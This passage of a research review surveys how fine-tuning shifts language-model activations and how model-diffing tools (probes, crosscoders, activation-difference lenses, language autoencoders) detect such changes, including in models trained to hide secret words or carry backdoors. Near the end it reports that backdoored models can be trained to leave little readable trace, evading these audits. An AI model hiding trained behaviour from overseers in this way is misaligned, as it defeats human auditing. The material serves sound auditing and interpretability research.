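Tsatsos similarly found that the transferred probes worked about as well as before, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The last column shows how far their AUC on XSTest fell short of that of a probe refitted to the same descendant.

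| Base model and descendant | Rotation | Change in base probe's AUC | Shortfall from refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | 0.025 |
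| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | 0.010 |

Across eight descendants of four base models, the angle and the change in AUC have a correlation of about −0.8, with larger rotations going with slightly worse results, although Tsatsos sees no clear relation between them. But the change in AUC also depends on how easy the descendant's activations are to separate. The shortfall from a refitted probe takes this into account, and its correlation with the angle is only about 0.15. Neither correlation is precise with so few models, but the angle was clearly a poor guide to how far the original probe fell short of a refitted one.

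A rotation of 30 degrees is hard to interpret without knowing how far other directions moved. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. There are 35 ways to split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, and each split gave one direction, with prompts labelled by the set they belonged to. The other three directions used labels for whether the prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median.

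Distillation rotated the control directions about as much as the safety direction. In three model families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than any of the 35 directions from the group splits, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less than any of them. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. The rotation therefore seems to be a general effect of distillation. Without the controls, readers could easily have taken it as evidence that distillation specifically changed how the models represent harm.

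The probes performed worse on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The base models' probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench, so the Llama probe's advantage over it shrank to 0.03 on OR-Bench. The probes still transferred, with changes in AUC between −0.015 and +0.053, but part of what transferred was a sensitivity to alarming language.

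Tsatsos did not measure the models' behaviour or run causal tests, so the study shows that the information stayed readable, but not that the models use it. A probe can read information that a model does not use. For example, the base probe works well on Llama-3.1-8B's chat version, but removing the base model's refusal direction hardly affects that version's refusals.

### Similar drift with different effects on performance

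A more direct test is to give models similar amounts of representation drift and compare how well they perform. *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient* (Tonmoy, 2026) did this with E5-base-v2, a text encoder for search. The model turns each text into a vector, and a search engine returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Its original contrastive training taught it to place matching texts close together and other texts further apart.

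Tonmoy fine-tuned E5 on search passages, either by continuing the contrastive training or by training it to predict masked words. Tonmoy measured CKA and how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. The last two columns give the change in search quality, in percentage points of NDCG, on a general web-search test and a medical one.

| Change to E5 | Neighbours kept | CKA | Web search | Medical search |
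|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, LoRA | 60% | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive training, all weights | 57% | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Random noise added to weights | 57% | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked-word training, LoRA | 43% | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |
| Random low-rank change, same size as contrastive LoRA's | 97% | 1.00 | 0.0 | +3.4 |

Masked-word training did far more damage than contrastive training, but some of the extra damage may come from greater drift. Masked-word training moved the representations further on both measures, although Tonmoy describes the amount of drift as matched. Full contrastive training and random noise are better matched, since both kept 57 per cent of neighbours, yet noise lowered medical search quality by 6.6 points and contrastive training by only 1.6. The noise result comes from a single run, while the contrastive results are averages of three.

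The BERT results make a stronger case, because the model that drifted further improved more. BERT kept 84 per cent of neighbours and gained 1.2 points on medical search after masked-word training, compared with 32 per cent and 16 points after contrastive training. BERT had first learned by predicting masked words, so more of the same training changed little, while contrastive training taught it to do something it had been bad at. Drift can therefore accompany harm, improvement or neither, depending on how the new training relates to the old training and to the task. Tonmoy concludes that these similarity scores should be used to detect change, not to estimate its effects. This seems right for chat models too, though the study tested only encoders.

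The same study shows how a badly fitted probe can make drift look like a gain. Tonmoy trained probes to sort banking questions by topic using E5's vectors. A probe with 2,000 training examples and a fixed penalty on large weights was 63.5 per cent accurate on the original model and about 78 per cent accurate after contrastive training. A probe with 10,000 examples and a tuned penalty stayed at about 93 per cent throughout. The weaker probe may have detected a real change in how easy the topics were to learn, which is what minimum-description-length probing measures. But the original model already contained the information, so the weaker probe's improvement does not show that fine-tuning added any.

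### Stable activations and shifting features

Activations can also look stable when another measure shows a large change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) trained four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks. Chopra compared each copy with the original by the cosine similarity of their activations, then repeated the comparison on the activations' sparse autoencoder features. The dictionary of 262,000 features came from the original model and stayed fixed.

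| Training task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests (safety) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra argues that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning. Part of the contrast comes from how the two scores work. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is about 28 per cent as long as the whole activation. That is large enough that real changes could have occurred. Very large coordinates can also keep a cosine high when the other coordinates change.

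Sparse features can also exaggerate small changes. In this dictionary, a feature counts as zero until its strength passes a threshold, then jumps to its full value. A slight shift in an activation can therefore switch on features just below their thresholds and switch off those just above. Adding random changes of the same size to the original activations would show how much feature change to expect from this effect alone, but Chopra does not report such a control.

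Chopra also pushed the original activations along the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. At layer 22, features related to computer code made up 40 per cent of the sample for sentence inference and 25 per cent for mathematics, although neither task involved programming. Chopra interprets this as a side effect of fine-tuning that spreads to unrelated abilities. However, the samples contained only 10 and 20 features, and the study did not test the models' coding ability, so the changes may have had no practical effect.

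The paper's conclusion that safety training is unusual in mostly affecting early layers appears to come from how Chopra counted features. For safety training, Chopra counted 30 changed features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But Chopra kept the ten most frequently switched features for each unusual direction of change, and found three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts reflect the number of directions rather than how many features changed. In the table, safety training changed layer 7 slightly less than sentence inference or mathematics did.

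### Drift from irrelevant padding

In medicine, a placebo shows how much patients improve without the active ingredient. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to representation drift. It studies prompt adaptation, which changes what surrounds the input and leaves all the model's weights frozen. Its results are therefore not direct evidence about fine-tuning, but it uses much the same measurements that researchers use on fine-tuned models.

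They had Gemma 2 2B label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or an attack on someone's identity. They improved its prompt in three ways:

- An automated search rewrote the text of the instruction.
- Prompt tuning added learned vectors to the input.
- Prefix tuning gave the attention heads in every layer extra learned keys and values.

With the largest training set, and ignoring label order, these raised the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.66, 0.80 and 0.81 respectively. Adding irrelevant padding to the original prompt, as a placebo, made the model worse at the task.

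The padding still reproduced several supposed signs of adaptation. In layer 6, an average shift shared by all comments accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared change from each real adaptation and 95 per cent of that from padding. In layer 18, the change left after subtracting the average shift was spread over 476 to 573 dimensions for the real adaptations and 500 for padding. Padding also made probes trained with the original prompt less accurate, as the real adaptations did. A researcher who saw only these measurements could easily mistake the padding for a useful adaptation.

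The padding placebo moved the activations much less than the learned adaptations did. After the researchers subtracted the averages, layer 18 activations had a cosine similarity with the original ones of 0.85 under padding, 0.70 under the rewritten instruction, 0.47 under prompt tuning and 0.16 under prefix tuning. The experiment shows that these signs can appear without any benefit, but not that all the drift from the real adaptations was generic.

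### Which part of the change affects the output

To find out which changes mattered, Aleksandrov and colleagues intervened on the model while it ran with its original prompt. They first added the average shift from an adaptation to the activation at the last prompt token. The average shift from prefix tuning recovered 1.9 per cent of the improvement, as did a random shift of the same size. For the rewritten instruction, the average shift recovered 2.3 per cent and the random shift 2.4 per cent, with wide margins of error because there was little improvement to recover.

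This was a weak version of the test because the added vector was at most 20 per cent as long as the activation. Prefix tuning turned the activation at layer 18 by about 60 degrees on average, which requires a change at least 87 per cent as long as the original activation. A longer vector might have had more effect, and adding the prefix average at every generated token did recover about 9 per cent of the improvement.

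A later experiment tested the constant shift under more favourable conditions. For each adaptation, the researchers trained a single vector to reproduce it and added that vector to the last layer at every generated token. The model's F1 was 0.60 with the vector for prompt tuning and 0.54 with the one for prefix tuning, both below the 0.62 it scored without any vector. They then trained a correction that depended on the current activation, which raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.77. Most of the benefit from these two adaptations therefore came from changes that differed between inputs, which a comparison of average activations would miss.

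The researchers also transferred the exact change for each comment. They ran the model with two different adaptations, took the difference between the activations at the last prompt token in block 20 of 26 (numbered from 0), and added it to the first run. They then measured how much closer this brought the model's predictions for the next token to those of the second run:

share transferred = 1 − KL(second run ‖ patched run) / KL(second run ‖ first run)

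They summed each KL divergence over all the comments before dividing. The patch transferred 92 per cent of the difference between the rewritten instruction and prompt tuning, and 83 per cent of the difference between the rewritten instruction and prefix tuning.

These figures show that most of the difference had reached one token's activation by that layer. However, adding the whole difference is the same as replacing the activation with the one from the second run, which in the last block would transfer 100 per cent of the difference by construction. A high figure five blocks earlier is therefore not very surprising. The patches also covered only the first token of the answer, and they compared two adaptations with each other, not with the original prompt. The trained corrections are better evidence about the improvement itself, because the researchers scored complete answers.

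### Placebos, control directions and interventions

These problems suggest that a sound comparison needs a placebo, a control direction and an intervention, because each rules out a different mistake. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for auditing updated models in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They argue that auditors should use placebo controls to separate the effect under study from generic training drift, and that their explanations should lead to predictions that interventions can test.

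The best control for a fine-tuned model is usually another model fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, with the same training method, number of steps and data format, but on data that lacks the feature under study. For a model trained on bad medical advice, this could be a copy trained on good medical advice. Random changes to the weights are a poor substitute. In Tonmoy's experiment, random changes of the same size as the LoRA update barely changed the representations, and noise large enough to change them itself damaged the model.

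A placebo can even reverse a conclusion. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) examined why putting worked examples in a prompt can make a model perform worse. One explanation is that the examples distort the model's representations, so larger shifts should go with worse performance. The study used random text as a placebo to separate the effect of the examples' content from that of a longer prompt. Larger shifts due to content then went with better performance, with a rank correlation of 0.65, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The control needed only one extra run of the model per example.

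Control directions test whether a result is specific to the property being studied. Random directions are the easiest to make, but they are the weakest control. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 coordinates. A random direction therefore barely overlaps with any given direction the model uses. Directions fitted to unrelated labels, like the ones Tsatsos built, are a harder test because they reflect real differences between the inputs.

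*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows why the choice of control matters. Researchers fine-tuned a student model on a teacher's outputs, and the student picked up the teacher's preference for owls. They then restricted movement during training along a direction linked to that preference and, for comparison, along two control directions. Restricting a direction perpendicular to the owl direction lowered the preference score only from 0.154 to 0.130, but restricting a direction fitted to shuffled animal labels lowered it to 0.026. Restricting the owl direction still controlled drift most tightly, but it was clearly not the only restriction that greatly reduced the preference. The effect would have looked much more specific if the researchers had used only the perpendicular control.

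A clear pattern in the activations may have no role in the behaviour, so checking whether it matters requires an intervention. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) studied how models compare quantities, without fine-tuning them. Late layers arranged quantities in a clear geometric order, but changing the activations there did not affect the comparison. In layer 5, where the order was less clear, changing the activation along the magnitude direction shifted the answer's probability by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a random direction.

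The three checks are most informative together. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's rate of bad medical advice from 2 to 40 per cent, and a researcher finds a direction along which its activations have moved. Undoing that movement in the fine-tuned model lowers the rate to 10 per cent, while undoing the movement along a control direction lowers it to 36 per cent. These are drops of 30 and 4 points, so about 26 points are specific to the direction the researcher found. If adding the same movement to the base model raises its rate to 30 per cent, the change is also enough to produce much of the behaviour.

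If the placebo model, which was trained on good advice, has activations that move just as far along the same direction but doesn't give bad advice, the movement can't fully explain the bad advice. It might matter only in combination with something else that the harmful data changed. If the placebo model's activations hardly move along that direction, the link between the movement and the harmful data is much stronger.

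Aleksandrov and colleagues used all three checks, but on a model whose weights never changed. Tsatsos used control directions but no intervention, and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* used interventions but no placebo fine-tune. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that drift is a poor guide to behaviour, but the evidence about which fine-tuning changes do matter is still limited to particular models and tasks.

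## Whether a fine-tune can be read from activation differences alone

A probe trained to detect harmful requests will not show that fine-tuning has also made the model favor cats in its answers. Model diffing studies the internal differences between two related models, and some of its methods start from the difference and then try to interpret it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares this with software review, in which engineers concentrate on what has changed since the last version.

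To test such methods, researchers need fine-tuned models whose changes they already know. They use "model organisms", which are deliberately trained to have an unusual property, such as repeating a particular false fact.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simplest of these methods, the Activation Difference Lens. It requires the weights of both models and some ordinary web text, but not the fine-tuning data or any guess about what the data contained.

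The researchers ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and recorded the activations at the middle layer. For each of the five positions j, they then averaged the difference over all the texts:

δ_j = mean over texts of (h_tuned,j − h_base,j)

Averaging activation differences across texts brings out whatever change fine-tuning makes to all of them. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same small vector to every activation, plus a second change that varies from text to text. If the second change is independent across texts and has a mean of zero, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks it to about a hundredth (1/√10,000) of its typical length. A constant shift a tenth as long as the varying part would then be about ten times as long as what remained of that part. For the same reason, the method can barely detect changes that occur only on particular kinds of input.

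The next step is to turn each average difference into words. The researchers used two methods, the logit lens and Patchscope, and Patchscope worked better. It uses a prompt made of repeated pairs, each consisting of a word, an arrow and the same word again. The researchers replace the activation at the end of this prompt with the average difference, and the model continues the pattern by outputting whatever word the difference most resembles. For a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". For a model trained only on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

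The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the activation difference at every token while it answered 20 ordinary prompts. They used the largest multiple of the difference that still gave coherent text. When they asked the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80 per cent of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. However, the language model used to judge relevance had information about the subject of the data. A fairer test is whether someone without that information can work out the subject.

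### Guessing what a model was trained to do

For that test, the researchers gave the decoded words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the aim of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5.

The tests covered 33 fine-tunes of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, six on a guessing game in which the model hides a secret word, and one on the number sequences. For comparison, other agents saw only the models' normal answers to the same 20 prompts and any further answers they requested.

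| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, and the agent with no further prompts did much better than the one with 50. But a grade of 2 doesn't require much detail. For a false-fact model, the agent only has to identify the general topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades require specific claims, such as baking at 450 degrees. Even with the lens, the agent earned a 4 for fewer than a third of the models. A copy trained on accurate baking advice might well produce "Culinary" too, so the words are better evidence of the data's topic than of its errors.

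### One dictionary for two models

The lens summarises the whole change at a position as one vector. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders, the shared dictionaries described earlier, which break both models' activations into many features. Each feature has one strength fᵢ for a given token but a separate direction in each model:

x_base ≈ b_base + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,base

x_tuned ≈ b_tuned + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,tuned

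Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus a penalty proportional to

Σ fᵢ (|dᵢ,base| + |dᵢ,tuned|)

The L1 penalty keeps most features inactive on any one token. If a feature is useful only for reconstructing the fine-tuned model, the penalty should shrink the length of its base-model direction to zero. Researchers therefore call a feature new when nearly all of its total length comes from its direction in the fine-tuned model.

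Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. The base-only and fine-tuned-only groups each contained between four and five thousand features, so about 99 per cent of the features were shared. Each shared feature has one direction in each model, and the two nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand features they were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that in those cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

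The 99 per cent partly reflects the crosscoder's training, which favours shared features because each one reduces the error in two models at once. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that fine-tuning reuses what pre-training built, although it comes from a real assistant rather than an artificial organism. Lindsey and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they could not readily interpret most of the features exclusive to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things.

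In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary trained on the base model, then train the dictionary further to see how its features change.

### Why many "chat-only" features were in both models

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new.

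The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept's true vector has length 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the concept's strength is 1, and training minimises the squared error plus 0.3 times the learned length. The best learned length is t − 0.15 for a true length t, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder learns a length of 1.85 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model although the base model has a weak version of it.

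In the second, called latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one concept as two features. The penalty for a shared feature is f(|d_base| + |d_chat|). The penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together is f|d_base| + f|d_chat|, which is the same. The dictionary can therefore list the concept twice, once as lost and once as new.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly new feature's chat direction and looked for traces of it in the base model. They found the multiplier β that best fits the feature to a target y:

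minimise over β: Σ |β f(x) d_chat − y(x)|²

For shrinkage, y is the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and for decoupling, y is the part it did reconstruct. In each case the researchers divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A truly new feature should have a ratio near 0 for the unreconstructed part. They counted a feature as specific to the chat model if this ratio was below 0.2 and the ratio for the reconstructed part was below 0.5.

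Most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps an average of 100 features active per token and does not penalise their length. Without that penalty, a weak base direction no longer shrinks to zero. The limit on active features also discourages storing one concept as two features, since both count towards the 100. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test.

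The same problem may affect Shi and colleagues' comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Some of the features that supervised fine-tuning seemed to add or remove could be artefacts, depending on how their crosscoders enforced sparsity.

### What the corrected crosscoder found in a chat model

Many of the remaining chat-only features were easy to interpret. One was active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another showed the reverse pattern. Others responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. Refusal in this model therefore seems to have several kinds of trigger, which a single refusal direction would not distinguish.

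To test whether the features matter, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations at layer 13, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features with the most chat-specific lengths closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two sets of predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original L1 crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific closed slightly more of the gap, so the length score did not identify the features that mattered most.

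All the features together closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start of answers and 59 per cent over whole answers. But the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than the part it captured, so the crosscoder evidently misses much of what fine-tuning changed.

Forty per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's special markers. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions came about as close to the chat model's as when they used the more specific half of the features. The markers clearly matter to how the chat model works, but the base model has had little training on them, so some of the "new" features may just reflect the chat format.

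A crosscoder can also make a representation that fine-tuning reused look like one it built. It gives each feature one strength for both models. If the base model uses a direction only for news reports, and the chat model uses it for both news reports and users' questions, one shared strength cannot describe both models. The crosscoder may add a second feature for the questions, which will look chat-only even though the base model already used its direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate new concepts from old ones that have become active in new situations, a change that Galichin and colleagues call feature drift.

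Feature-based methods also need to be compared with simply reading what the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model asked to describe differences in behaviour did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Making crosscoders sensitive to small changes

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Those effects contribute so little to the total reconstruction error that the dictionary spends its places on common features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the training objective that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models:

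loss_Δ = |(x_tuned − x_base) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ,tuned − dᵢ,base)|²

The sum leaves out the fifth of the dictionary reserved for shared features, so those features cannot account for the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers.

They report that, in tests on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method found features that controlled the trained behaviour, outperformed other methods based on sparse autoencoders and matched the Activation Difference Lens. In a model trained on false documents about an abortion vote in Kansas, the strongest feature was most active on words such as "abortion", "Kansas" and "majority".

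Matching the lens is a modest result for Delta-Crosscoder, which trained on about 200 million tokens, whereas the lens needs 50,000 from each model. Kassem and colleagues also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training whenever they had it, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. The crosscoder may have an advantage because its features can be inspected and switched off individually, while the lens gives only one average per position.

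### Putting the difference into sentences

Lists of words and features still need someone to interpret them. In October 2026, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to get a description directly. A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks. One writes a text describing an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the reward for both:

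reward = −2(1 − cos(original, rebuilt))

These networks had been trained on single activations, so the researchers first tested whether they could handle sums and differences of activations, using analogies such as king − man + woman, where the expected answer is "queen". At the most informative position, the descriptions included the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

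They then described the differences between four chat models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 20 versions of each that were fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most versions, and the clearest signals came from tokens before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to answer anything. A control showed that some of these successes were false. The descriptions often mentioned "book" whichever word the model was hiding, so a mention of "book" is weak evidence that the model is hiding that word.

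The new method did less well on emergent misalignment. The researchers compared it with the Activation Difference Lens and with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. An agent used each method's results to describe three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuned on | Difference lens | Activation oracle | Language autoencoder | Up to five prompts, no activations |
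|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods beat the agent without activations, but their ranking is based on three versions of one model. The autoencoder had difficulty partly because its descriptions usually opened with the genre of a text, such as a blog article, which the agent mistook for the main finding. Further training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right secret word from 9 to 36 per cent on new versions of Qwen, but only from 6 to 10 per cent on Gemma.

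An autoencoder trained on the original model also has to work on the fine-tuned one. It did for most of the light fine-tunes but became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. The method may therefore fail on the largest changes, where a readable description would be especially useful.

### Are narrow fine-tunes realistic?

Nearly all the models whose training aim has been successfully identified were fine-tuned on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that these models may not be representative of ordinary chat training. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by representing cakes whatever the input. The paper treats this as a form of overfitting and tests the idea with an intervention.

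Let u be a unit vector along the average difference. In the fine-tuned model, the researchers replaced the activation's component along u with the base model's:

h_new = h_tuned − [u·(h_tuned − h_base)] u

This made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, as expected if they had overfit. Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama 3.2 model got better at predicting ordinary text. Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced components along control directions, which were differences between pairs of the base model's own activations. The Gemma result is therefore inconclusive.

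Changing the training data gave stronger evidence. Adding just 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Using fewer false documents also weakened the trace, but the models then learned the false facts less well. Mixing in web text reduced learning similarly in Llama but much less in Qwen and Gemma, which could keep most of what they learned while the trace faded. Failing to read a fine-tune from activation differences is therefore weak evidence that it taught the model nothing.

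Ordinary chat training left little or no trace that the lens could detect, and training on a somewhat broader specialist domain left an intermediate one. The researchers also compared base models with chat models that had later been trained on false facts, so the difference included all the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, which suggests the narrow training accounted for most of the average difference.

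That finding does not mean that chat training changes little inside a model. The crosscoder found interpretable changes in Gemma 2 2B, many of which appeared on template markers or particular kinds of request. The lens averages over the opening tokens of web pages, where few such features would be active. Narrow fine-tuning seems to add a large constant shift, while chat training mostly makes changes that depend on the input, so a method that is excellent at finding constant shifts can still miss the effects of chat training.

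A shift can be too small to noticeably affect a crosscoder's reconstruction error and still be clear in an average over 10,000 texts. This explains why Kassem and colleagues describe the changes from narrow fine-tuning as small and hard to find, even though they are easy to detect with the lens.

The warning also applies to some of the evidence for the rival views of fine-tuning. The work on personas and shared attention heads used models trained entirely on bad advice. Those experiments included interventions on behaviour, so the constant shift doesn't explain away their results. But it may have made the changes more uniform than they would be after varied training.

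### What would settle the dispute

One useful experiment would train a series of models on the same false fact, mixed with increasing amounts of unrelated data, and keep only the models that had clearly learned the fact. If the diffing methods ranked in the same order throughout the series, narrowly fine-tuned models would be a fair way to compare them, even if they overstated how well every method works. Repeating the attention-head experiments on such a series would show whether the same heads still matter once the trace in the activation differences has disappeared.

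Better controls would help too. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained five different backdoors into versions of Qwen3.5-4B. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections from comparisons with the base model turned out to be false, because the controls gave similar results.

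Petrowitsch and colleagues also showed that a fine-tune can contain a hidden behaviour without leaving an obvious trace. When they penalised the backdoored models for differing from the base model on prompts without the trigger, the words that revealed the behaviour fell far down the lens's lists. The same happened with *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares only the two models' scores for the next token. The best method based on weight differences was mostly unaffected, although other changes to the training or the weights could hide a backdoor from weight-based methods. Narrow training therefore commonly leaves readable traces on unrelated text as a side effect, but a model can learn the behaviour without them.

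The most convincing test would use ordinary post-training whose effects are already known. For example, researchers could run a diffing method on the Olmo-3-7B checkpoints from before and after the DPO stage that made the model more sycophantic, and see whether it identifies the sycophancy without any description of what changed. A control trained for the same number of steps on preference data that doesn't raise sycophancy would show whether the method had detected the increase in sycophancy or just the effects of DPO training.

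## Who can run these comparisons

Most of the experiments described so far used open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and examine. The leading commercial models run only on their developers' servers. Outsiders can send these models text and read the answers but can't see the activations, so they can't compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning unless the developer helps.

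### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between.

| What the researcher gets | What it allows | What is still missing |
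|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Comparing behaviour | Any direct view of the cause |
| Token probabilities | Detecting small changes in how likely each next token is | All the intermediate layers |
| A fine-tuning service | Training the model on chosen data and questioning the result | The weights and activations of both versions |
| Activations on a remote server | Probes, similarity scores, patching and steering | A copy of the weights |
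| Full weights | All of the above, and comparing the weights themselves | Often the training data and earlier checkpoints |

Later rows don't always offer more than earlier ones. A fine-tuning service lets a researcher create a new model, but may let them study it only through its answers. Services that return token probabilities usually return them for only a few of the most likely tokens, which can hide a behaviour that fine-tuning has made slightly more likely but still rare.

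### Why both checkpoints matter

If a developer releases only the post-trained model, researchers can still probe it, steer it and ablate its directions. These methods can show what the assistant represents and uses, but not what post-training changed. Without the base model, researchers can't transfer a probe from it, measure the angle between its directions and the assistant's, or subtract its activations from the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues could check whether base models already varied along the refusal direction only because they had access to those models.

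Another developer's base model is a poor substitute because its activations use different coordinates. Researchers can instead treat the released assistant as the "base" and fine-tune it themselves, as Nadaf did with harmful advice. This works well for studying new fine-tuning, but researchers learn little from it about the developer's own training.

Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 all come in base and chat versions. Olmo 3 is even more useful because its developers also released checkpoints from between the stages of post-training. Some very large models have public base versions too, including DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. OpenAI released only the post-trained versions of its gpt-oss models, and Alibaba released base versions of the smaller Qwen3 models but not the largest. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones in ability, so even those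 with both checkpoints available are not quite at the frontier.

### Memory and storage

In 16-bit form each weight takes two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB and fits on a single good graphics card. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 TB, which would fill 25 processors with 80 GB of memory each and leave no room for processing text. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for a well-equipped academic lab at about 70 billion parameters. Beyond that, researchers have to spread the model across several machines and adapt their experiment code to the split.

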